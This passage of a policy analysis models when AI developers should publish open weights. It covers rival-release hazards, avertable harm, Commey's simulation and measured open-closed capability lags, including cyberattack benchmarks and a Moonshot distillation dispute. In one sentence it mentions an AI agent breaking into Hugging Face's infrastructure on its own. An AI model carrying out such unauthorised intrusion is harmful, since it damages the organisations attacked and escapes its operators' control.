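0.1(1 − g/2) / [0.1(1 − g/2) + 0.8(1 − g)].

| Probability that B would have published after a pass (g) | Probability that the model is dangerous | Value to A of publishing |
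|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | −6.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −30 |

If g is above about 0.77, A should not publish even if its own test found nothing. Several silent rivals can also be reason enough not to publish, even if each is less predictable. For example, with three silent rivals and a g of 0.5 for each, the probability of danger is 0.30.

A can infer less from B's silence if their models differ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that B's model is guaranteed to match A's in being safe or dangerous, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. If g is 0.8, the probability of danger is then 0.19 instead of 0.27, and A should still publish. A also learns almost nothing from B's silence if B usually keeps its weights private for commercial reasons, because g is then close to zero.

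Both firms reason this way, so both wait longer than they would if they could see each other's results. In one of Bobtcheff and colleagues' numerical cases, the project is good with probability 0.5, a successful launch pays 1 and launching costs 0.7. Each firm discovers a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year. If the firms can see each other's failures, both plan to launch after 0.53 years. If they can't, neither launches before 1.06 years, and each chooses a random date after that, with a median of about 1.7 years. A lone firm with a discount rate of 0.35 would wait 2.5 years.

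The longer wait delays bad launches but doesn't prevent any. In this case, 43 percent of bad projects go ahead whether or not the firms see each other's failures, compared with 13 percent for the lone firm. When failures are private, each firm tests for longer but learns less from its rival, and the two effects cancel out.

A planner who cares more about failed launches than the firms do would still prefer firms to launch later. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore warn that forcing firms to disclose their failures can backfire when the winner takes everything. Disclosure is easier to justify when the second firm also earns something, which is probably true of most open-weight releases. Their warning is therefore a weak argument against laboratories sharing safety test results.

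The winner's curse also does not stop firms from rushing when launching without a test is already profitable on average. Winner-takes-all competition then leads both firms to launch on the first day. Two developers in the worked example would do the same, because publishing immediately is worth 2.

### Front-runners and followers

These reasons for waiting apply differently to the developer of the best open model and to one that is behind.

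| Reason to wait | Developer at the front of open models | Developer that trails |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would reply at once | Strong if the nearest rivals also have hosted sales to protect | Weak if it has few sales to lose |
| The model will improve | Moderate, because its model would already be the best available | Strong, because users may ignore a model that is worse than the current best |
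| Following is cheaper | Moderate, because publishing would help its competitors | Strong while it is still training |
| Rivals may be unable or unwilling to publish | Strong, because it may be the only one ready to do so | Weak, because others have already published better models |
| A rival's release is an experiment | Weak, because nobody has published weights with the new capability | Strong, because it can watch what happens to the leader's model |
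| A rival's silence may be bad news | Weak if its open rivals are simply behind | Strong if several developers usually publish but have held back similar models |

A trailing developer has more to gain than the front-runner from watching others. The front-runner has to rely mainly on its own tests and on the chance that no rival is ready to publish. It can learn a little from closed laboratories with comparable models, since misuse of their hosted versions may reveal a danger before anyone publishes weights. But the safeguards on those versions may hide what the models could do without them.

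A front-runner with an existing business may launch first even though it would rather follow. Dutta and colleagues consider an incumbent that would lose its current income by launching a new product, and a newcomer with no such income to lose. Both would prefer to come second with the better product. If the newcomer lets its own best launch date pass, the incumbent can infer that the newcomer intends to follow, and its best response is then to launch first.

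The incumbent launches first only if its existing income is below a certain level. Above that level, the incumbent waits and the newcomer launches first. By this reasoning, a front-runner with modest hosted sales may have to publish its weights before a trailing rival does, while one with very large hosted sales can let the rival publish first.

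## How much harm can a delay still avert if comparable weights will appear anyway?

Society suffers the same harm whichever developer's weights an attacker uses. A developer that loses a race to release its model loses the benefits of being first, but it doesn't have to answer for what people do with the rival's model. If comparable weights will appear sooner or later, withholding can only postpone the harm, so its value to society depends on how much the delay is worth.

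### The avertable share

Suppose that dangerous weights cause harm at a steady rate of h a year once they are public. At a discount rate of ρ, the harm from publishing today adds up to h/ρ. Now suppose that the developer never publishes, and that comparable weights appear from someone else at a rate of λ a year. The probability that nobody has published by time t is e^(−λt), and withholding prevents harm only for as long as that remains true. The expected harm it averts is therefore

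∫ h × e^(−λt) × e^(−ρt) dt = h/(ρ+λ),

where the integral runs from today onwards without end. Dividing this by the total of h/ρ gives the avertable share:

ρ/(ρ+λ).

At a discount rate of 0.35, withholding the weights averts 64 percent of the harm if the rival release is five years away on average. It averts 26 percent if the release is a year away, 15 percent at six months and 3 percent at one month.

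Climate economists use the same fraction. In *The social value of offsets*, Groom and Venmans (2021) argue that storing carbon in a forest that may later burn down still has value because it delays the damage. A forest with a 20 percent chance of surviving for a century fails at a rate of about 1.6 percent a year. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, its storage is worth about 70 percent as much as permanent storage. A developer with a discount rate of 35 percent a year would reach the same 70 percent if a rival release were expected in almost seven years.

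Anything else that could end the delay adds to λ. Commey sums separate rates for theft, leaks, distillation, independent development and rival releases. If rivals publish at a rate of 0.5 a year, the avertable share is 41 percent. If the developer's own weights also leak at a rate of 0.2 a year, the share falls to 33 percent.

The formula assumes that the rival may appear at any moment, but this assumption changes the result little when the wait is short. If comparable weights were certain to appear in exactly six months, withholding would avert 16 percent of the harm instead of 15.

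Uncertainty about the rate itself matters much more. Suppose that λ is equally likely to be 0 or 4. The expected avertable share is then 54 percent, because in half the cases no rival ever publishes and withholding averts all the harm. Calculating the share from the average rate of 2 would give only 15 percent. A developer that isn't sure whether its rivals will publish at all should therefore average the shares, not the rates.

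### The worked example with a rival

The earlier example had a benefit B = 10, a harm H = 40 with probability p = 0.2, and a test of length T = 0.5 years. This version adds a rival that publishes comparable weights at a rate of λ, whatever the developer does. The rival's model is dangerous if the developer's is. The benefit and the harm both build up at a steady rate from the day anyone publishes.

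If the model is dangerous, testing spares society a net loss of H − B, but only until the rival publishes. That is worth p(H − B) times the avertable share. If the model is safe, society goes without the benefit until the developer finishes the test or the rival publishes, whichever happens first. The gain from testing over releasing now is the difference between the two:

[ρ/(ρ+λ)] × [p(H − B) − (1 − p)B(1 − e^(−(ρ+λ)T))].

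The table gives the results for a six-month test. The last column shows the gain to a developer that bears the full harm of its own release and gets nothing if the rival publishes first.

| λ per year | Average time until the rival publishes | Net harm averted | Benefit lost through delay | Society's gain from testing | Developer's gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 6.00 | 1.28 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
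| 0.2 | 5 years | 3.82 | 1.22 | 2.59 | 4.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.47 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.56 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 3 months | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.09 | −1.09 |
| 12 | 1 month | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.06 | −1.98 |

Society gains almost nothing from waiting to test when the rival is six months away, and it loses slightly when the rival is closer than about five months. But the loss never exceeds 0.1, however fast the rival is, while immediate release is worth 2. A rival that is about to publish will soon bring both the harm and the benefit anyway, so waiting prevents less harm and forgoes less benefit. The closer the rival is to publishing, the less it matters to society whether the developer tests first or releases immediately.

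The developer's gain is the second bracket of the formula, not multiplied by the avertable share. In this example, the developer and society therefore agree on whether to test, but the developer has more at stake. With a rival one month away, the developer loses nearly the whole value of its release by testing, while society loses 0.06. The losses differ because somebody else would capture most of that value anyway.

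This difference matters because developers can misjudge their rivals. If a developer publishes immediately because it believes its rival is a month away, but the rival is two years away, society loses 1.33, the value of the skipped test. If the developer makes the opposite mistake and tests for six months when the rival is a month away, society loses only 0.06. When λ is uncertain, society should therefore prefer the developer to err on the side of testing.

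A test can still be worth running when a rival is closer to release, but it has to be shorter. With these numbers, testing benefits society whenever the test's length T is below 1.39/(ρ+λ). The test can therefore last up to about a year if the rival is a year away, seven months if the rival is six months away, and 41 days if the rival is a month away.

Suppose the rival also tests its models, and publishes safe weights at a rate of 2 a year but dangerous ones at a rate of 1 a year. Society's gain from the developer's test then rises from 0.07 to 0.73, because withholding a dangerous model keeps such weights unavailable for twice as long on average. The calculation also treats the rival's rate as fixed, although one developer's release may prompt another's.

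### Partial substitutes

If a rival's weights replace only a share s of both the benefit and the harm, society's gain from testing is

s × (gain with the rival) + (1 − s) × (gain without a rival).

If the rival is six months away and its weights replace 80 percent of the effect (s = 0.8), the gain is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 4.72, or about 1.0. Almost all of it comes from the fifth that the rival can't replace. If the rival is only a month away, the gain is still 0.9. The six-month test would make society worse off only if the rival's weights replaced at least 98 percent of the effect.

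This probably overstates the case for testing, since it assumes that nobody ever supplies the missing fifth. If another model supplies it after two years on average, the gain is about 0.3, which is still more than four times the gain when the substitute is perfect.

The value of waiting also depends on whether the rival's weights fall short for attackers or for ordinary users. Suppose that the rival's weights, again six months away, give ordinary users everything they want but give attackers only four-fifths of what the withheld model would. The gain from testing is then 1.4. If the rival's weights instead serve attackers fully and ordinary users only in part, the gain is back to 0.07. Withholding no longer protects anyone once the rival publishes, so the developer can publish the same day and users lose nothing more. To judge whether a rival's release makes withholding pointless, a developer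 should therefore compare the two models on the dangerous tasks, because they may match on a general benchmark even if the rival's model can't help attackers with their most important step.

### How much depends on the discount rate?

The discount rate of 0.35 in these calculations is Commey's illustrative figure, about ten times the British government's standard rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets the rate for the first 30 years at 3.5 percent a year for most costs and benefits, and at 1.5 percent for effects on health and life. At these rates, a delay can avert a much smaller share of the harm.

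| Discount rate | Rival 5 years away | Rival 1 year away | Rival 6 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 64% | 26% | 15% |
| 3.5% | 15% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 1.5% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

At a lower discount rate, a delay averts a smaller share of the total harm but about the same amount. A total of 40 units at a discount rate of 35 percent corresponds to 14 units of harm a year. At 3.5 percent, the same 14 units a year add up to 400, because harm in the distant future counts for much more. Withholding the weights until a rival appears six months later averts 6.0 of the 40 units, or 6.9 of the 400, which is roughly half a year of harm in both cases. At ordinary social discount rates, then, a short delay averts a very small share of the harm. But the amount averted is what should be compared with the downsides of the delay.

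A rate as high as 0.35 can make sense if the danger fades with time. Groom and Venmans show that if the yearly damage grows at a rate x, the discount rate r in the formula becomes r − x. In their forest example, damage that grows by 2 percent a year reduces the value of the offset from 70 percent of permanent storage to about half. Damage that shrinks raises the offset's value, because x is negative. If the harm a given model can do falls by about 31.5 percent a year, a social discount rate of 3.5 percent has the same effect on the avertable share as a rate of 35 percent.

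But the higher discount rate applies only if the danger fades whether or not the weights are public, for instance because organisations patch their software in the meantime. If they start to adapt only after the weights are released, a delay just postpones the whole dangerous period, and the lower rate applies.

### When attackers find substitutes before defenders

A single λ assumes that comparable weights reach everyone at once. Commey uses two rates instead. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, obtain a substitute at rate λ_S because they can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Defenders, including small organisations and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack these routes and obtain a substitute at rate λ_D. Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ_S at 0.95 and λ_D at 0.70, or average waits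 of about 13 and 17 months.

His first proposition gives the discounted time that each group has the capability although the developer withholds it:

λ/[ρ(λ+ρ)].

The avertable share is the fraction of a group's discounted time with the capability that withholding the weights removes, compared with immediate release. At the baseline, it is 27 percent for attackers and 33 percent for defenders. Withholding therefore gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

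The second proposition concerns a particular date, t. If the capability is worth q to a group, release adds q × e^(−λt) to what that group can expect to have at that date. If it is equally useful to both sides, release adds 0.39q for attackers after one year and 0.50q for defenders. Differences in usefulness can reverse this order. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to them. Release then adds 0.68 for attackers after one year and 0.61 for defenders.

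Neither result settles whether the developer should release. The third proposition comes closer by giving a threshold for λ_S above which release is better for society. Controlled access is better as long as the attacker harm it averts exceeds the net gain from release's other effects. Suppose that sophisticated attackers would do 10 units of harm if they had the capability from today, and that the other effects of release, including misuse by less capable people and any irreversible losses, add up to a net gain of 3. Controlled access is then better while it averts more than 30 percent of the sophisticated attackers' harm. At ρ = 0.35, this holds until λ_S reaches about 0.8 a year. If the other effects add up to a net loss, no value of λ_S makes release better, and if they add up to a net gain of more than 10, release is better even when attackers have no other route.

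Unequal access can also make testing a net loss in the worked example. Suppose that comparable weights become public at a rate of only 0.2 a year, but sophisticated attackers can also use private channels, so they obtain the capability at a total rate of 2 a year. If these attackers would do half of the harm, society's gain from the six-month test falls from 2.59 to 0.64. If they would do three-quarters of it, society loses 0.33 by testing, more than three times the largest possible loss when everyone gains access together. The claim that society has little reason to hurry therefore depends on how the capability spreads, because a rival's open release also gives defenders access, while theft helps only attackers.

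Rivals' public releases also reduce attackers' advantage over defenders. In Commey's baseline, attackers have the capability for 73 percent of the discounted time and defenders for 67 percent. If public releases alone gave both groups an acquisition rate of 4 a year, and attackers still gained an extra 0.25 a year from private channels, the gap would shrink from 6.4 percentage points to 0.4. Frequent open releases by rivals therefore weaken both the argument that withholding weights favours attackers and the argument that it stops them.

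### What Commey's simulation shows

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The comparison treats large capability gaps as disproportionately harmful and includes a one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights, both of which the propositions leave out or simplify.

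At the baseline inputs, early access for defenders scores −1.07, open weights with safeguards −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted weights −1.96. Higher scores are better for society, but the units have no meaning outside the model.

In Commey's formulas, safeguarded weights lead controlled access by 0.35. Release gains 0.74 from general benefits such as privacy and local control, and 0.59 because defenders are better equipped against sophisticated attackers. It loses 0.60 to opportunistic misuse by people who would not have sought out a substitute, and 0.38 to irreversibility. Without the assumed advantage in general benefits, controlled access would lead by 0.40. If these are the only two options, safeguarded release scores higher at the baseline once λ_S exceeds about 0.34 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of three years for a substitute.

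Since none of these inputs is a measurement, Commey varied thirteen of them together across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 percent of cases, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones, where it was almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4 percent.

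The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 25.3 percent of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' substitution, and in 12.9 percent in the fastest quarter. Opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference, raising the share from 2.5 percent in its lowest quarter to 38.2 percent in its highest. The assumed benefits of release also mattered more than the speed of substitution. Considering only how soon determined attackers will catch up therefore leaves out much of what determines whether controlled access is best. Commey held the discount rate fixed, so the simulation can't show how much the results depend on it.

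The model also works less well when the substitute is a rival's public release. In the model, general benefits and opportunistic misuse under controlled access stay fixed at low levels forever, even after attackers and defenders have found substitutes. This is reasonable if substitutes spread through theft or private deals. But once a rival publishes comparable weights, ordinary users and opportunists can download them too, and the difference between the policies largely disappears. The avertable share is a better guide in that case.

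### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the risk that an open model adds to what is already possible with closed models or older technology. To assess it, they ask analysts to:

- identify the threat and who would carry it out;
- establish how much of that risk exists without open models;
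- establish what defences exist already;
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
- consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition;
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its steps for assessing risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six of them incomplete. Those six may still be right, but none was enough to show that open models had increased the risk.

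Two of their cases show how much the answer can vary. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the operator of a hosted model would struggle to tell a malicious search from a legitimate one. But they judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Image-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open models that users had adapted for the purpose let people without any skill make them.

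The judgement on vulnerabilities is from early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated such searches with open models. It predates AI agents that can break into a company's infrastructure on their own, as one did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The method is still sound, but it has to be reapplied as models improve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

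A developer can compare its model with existing ones before it publishes the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, compared it with existing open and closed models, and concluded that releasing it would add only limited harm.

Marginal risk is measured against what exists on the day of release, whereas the avertable share also depends on what will be released later. In the worked example, nobody has published comparable weights, so publication adds an expected harm of 8. If a rival is expected to publish its own in six months, withholding averts only about 1.2 of that. A developer that looks only at marginal risk will overestimate how much harm it can avert by withholding, and one that treats the rival's expected release as if it had already happened will wrongly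 conclude that it can avert none.

The choice of baseline can also hide a risk that builds up over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from those with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. In the case of fake images, a new open image model may add a lot to what people could do with older editing software but very little to what they can do with the open models already on their computers.

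Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the total rises by 63 percent. The problem gets worse when companies measure their models against their competitors', as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some now do.

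### Who has no substitute?

Withholding weights does most to stop people who have no other way to get the capability. Under Commey's second proposition, if opportunistic users have a λ close to zero, release at any date gives them nearly the full value of the capability, because they would otherwise have had almost none of it. A state agency that has its own substitute gains almost nothing from the release.

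Tse and colleagues divide the people who may use open weights into four groups:

- ordinary users, who run models as they find them and copy published tricks for getting round safeguards;
- skilled developers, who can modify a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully;
- well-resourced actors, whose means are comparable to those of the original developer.

Few people can run the largest models themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open weights to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. Users who can't run it themselves may be able to rent access to it from a hosting company.

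Safeguards that an expert can remove may still be useful. In Commey's baseline, the default safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce what defenders can do with the model by 13 percent. They don't stop sophisticated attackers at all, yet safeguarded weights score much better than minimally restricted ones. The 62 percent is an assumption, and it would be too high if versions without the safeguards spread quickly.

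How long a delay protects the public from opportunistic users depends on when those users can get a model they can run. Suppose the withheld model would fit on a laptop, while the rival's weights, six months away on average, need a data centre. If someone produces a version of the rival's model that fits on a laptop after a further year on average, withholding averts 37 percent of the opportunists' harm. It would avert only 15 percent if the rival's weights ran on a laptop from the start. The figure would also be 15 percent if the withheld model needed a data centre too and took just as long to shrink, because publishing it would not give these users immediate access either.

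## How soon do comparable weights appear?

In 2026, open models have typically matched the best closed ones after four to eight months, depending on the test and the date from which the lag is measured. Another open developer usually overtakes the best open model two or three months after its release. Many users wait longer still, because the largest open models need hardware that few people own. The lag between closed and open models is the relevant one for a closed laboratory considering publishing its weights, while the lag between open developers is relevant to the developer of the best open model.

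### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day in the period, Epoch finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and counts the time since then as the lag.

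"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

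Epoch measures the lag from when closed models pull ahead of the open one. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to count from that model's release, which gives a longer period. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the first open model to pass it by Epoch's scores was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, so they may be further ahead than public comparisons show.

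Other tests give different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Earlier estimates varied just as much. Epoch estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, using different tests, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The average lag is therefore a poor guide to how long open models will take to match any one capability.

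### The lag on cyberattacks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag on a dangerous capability. It compares two open models with closed ones on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. The main range requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

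| Test | Open model | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Matches Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matches Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Main cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Matches Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Main cyber range | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Falls below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts open models' lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's lag on the range was longer than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 was already seven months old and still did better, and it was not among the best closed models for cyberattacks.

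AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The ranges also have no active defenders. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Later results suggest this is taking longer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

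CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 at exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October 2026, Epoch put the cyber lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two figures don't show that the lag has grown since July.

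The lag also matters less once an open model is good enough for a particular attack. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Withholding a better model would not take that capability away from anyone who already has GLM-5.3.

### How long does an open model stay in front?

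The developer of the best open model has less time than a closed laboratory before comparable weights appear, because the next open developer is closer behind. Epoch's scores give roughly the following order from May 2025.

| Leading open model | Developer | Released | Score | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 8 weeks |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 18 weeks |
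| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 8 weeks |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 10 to 12 weeks |

The average is about eleven weeks. The last entry is a range because Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed Kimi K2.5 after ten weeks, but Epoch's table doesn't record whether GLM-5.1's weights were open. If they weren't, Kimi K2.5 kept the lead for two more weeks, until Moonshot's own Kimi K2.6 passed it.

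Comparable weights can appear before better ones. Kimi K2 Thinking came within 0.2 points of Alibaba's leading model after 15 weeks, and DeepSeek passed Alibaba's model three weeks later. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, larger than most of the differences between successive leaders. So on many tasks, users probably had an equally good alternative before a new model took the lead.

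The lead changed even faster in the summer of 2026. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 only a month after GLM-5.2 came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. If Epoch's cyber ranking is right, Kimi K3 was the strongest open model for cyberattacks for at most five weeks after Moonshot published its weights.

New leaders don't always arrive quickly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open releases between February 2023 and August 2026. They came two and a half months apart on average, but six months passed between OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5. The list is one researcher's selection and includes successive models from the same developer, so it only roughly shows how often a rival appears.

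### Who can run the weights?

People can use a model's capabilities only if they can run it or rent it from someone who does. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, but fewer will do if the user accepts slower output. AMD ran the model on eight of its own chips, which have enough memory to hold the weights of about 1.56 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with vLLM's popular software, gives a configuration for two servers of Nvidia H200 chips. Even these smaller setups are far beyond a home computer, though a university or a well-funded criminal group could probably afford one.

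Smaller models eventually bring similar abilities to cheaper machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The estimate also predates Kimi K3 and doesn't show how soon a model that fits on one card will match K3.

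For users who rent, price matters more than hardware. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open models through providers other than their developers, so an attacker's costs may differ.

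Licences can also delay access for users who obey them. Lambert notes that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. A hospital may have to wait until a hosting company has signed, while criminals can ignore such terms.

Commey therefore warns against treating the lag between release dates as the time that attackers or defenders need to obtain a substitute. He extends his model to include a delay between the release of weights and their effective use. At his baseline inputs, immediate release with safeguards is better than early access for selected defenders only if defenders put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated attackers.

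### From a lag to a hazard

Dividing 12 by a measured lag in months gives the yearly rival hazard λ used in the earlier formulas, so a mean wait of six months corresponds to a λ of 2 a year. The table shows the avertable share at a discount rate of 0.35, both for a rival that may arrive at any moment and for one that arrives on a known date.

| Evidence | Wait | λ per year | Avertable share, random arrival | Avertable share, known date |
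|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead of an open model | 11 weeks | 4.7 | 7% | 7% |
| Epoch's average lag | 4 months | 3 | 10% | 11% |
| Epoch's stricter rule | 6 months | 2 | 15% | 16% |
| Top of AISI's range in 2026 | 7 months | 1.7 | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-5 to the first open model above it | 8.4 months | 1.4 | 20% | 22% |
| Top of AISI's range in 2025 | 10 months | 1.2 | 23% | 25% |

Whether the date of a rival release is treated as random or known matters more when a closed model has been on sale for a while. Suppose the average lag is six months and four months have passed. If rivals arrive at a constant rate, the expected wait is still six months, and withholding the weights still averts 15 percent of the harm. If the lag is always six months, only two months are left, and withholding averts 6 percent.

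The timing of some releases is fairly predictable. Moonshot, for example, published major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. But a regular schedule doesn't guarantee that the next model will match a particular capability. The developer should also measure a rival's catch-up time from the day any closed laboratory reached the capability, because the rival may have been working towards it since then. A laboratory that is six months behind the best closed models has little time left before someone else publishes comparable weights.

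Measured lags also exclude capabilities that no open model has matched yet. Open models may take much longer than average to match a sudden jump such as Mythos Preview's. Withholding weights can prevent the most harm after such a jump, but that is also when past lags are least useful for predicting how soon open models will catch up.

### How can a developer speed up its rivals?

How soon comparable weights appear depends partly on what the developer does. Technical papers and hosted access help others replicate the model, and competitors learn from an announcement that a capability is possible and worth pursuing.

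Commey's model includes an equation for how hard an outsider will work to obtain a substitute. The outsider has a basic rate λ₀ without trying, and each unit of effort e adds k to that rate. Effort costs ce²/2, and each discounted year with the capability is worth v. If x is the part of the rate that comes from effort, the outsider's best choice satisfies

x(λ₀ + ρ + x)² = vk²/c.

Because k is squared, doubling the productivity of effort has the same effect on the rate as quadrupling the capability's value. If λ₀ is 0.5, ρ is 0.35 and the other inputs are all 1, the outsider needs about 12 months on average. Doubling the capability's value shortens this to 9.5 months, and doubling the productivity of effort shortens it to 7.6.

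An announcement mainly makes rivals value a capability more, whereas a published method or a hosted model makes their work more productive. By this reasoning, a developer that wants to protect its lead should worry more about what its papers and hosted models reveal than about publicity. But an announcement can also save rivals from trying approaches that don't work. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which demonstrated a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek published a capable open model of the same kind four months later, though one case isn't enough to establish how much the demonstration contributed.

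A developer that tests a model through hosted access before publishing the weights can see how people misuse it, but also gives rivals material to copy. In the earlier worked example, society gains 0.54 from a six-month test if the rival is a year away. If hosted access cut the rival's time to six months, the gain would fall to 0.07. Testing in private, or with a small group of trusted users, would avoid most of this loss.

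### Did Moonshot distil Kimi K3 from Claude?

The best-known dispute over distillation concerns Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* a further claim that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's head disagrees with the White House.

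Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the charge and argued that Chinese and American companies commonly use distillation.

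Moonshot's explanation doesn't rule out distillation, since a company can design a new architecture and still train it on another model's answers. But any distillation from Fable 5 probably happened late in training. Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index in mid-June, only a month before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

There is better evidence that distillation speeds up Chinese developers in general. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others. In November, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that stronger safeguards against distillation had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. If they are right, closed laboratories can lengthen the lag by protecting their hosted models.

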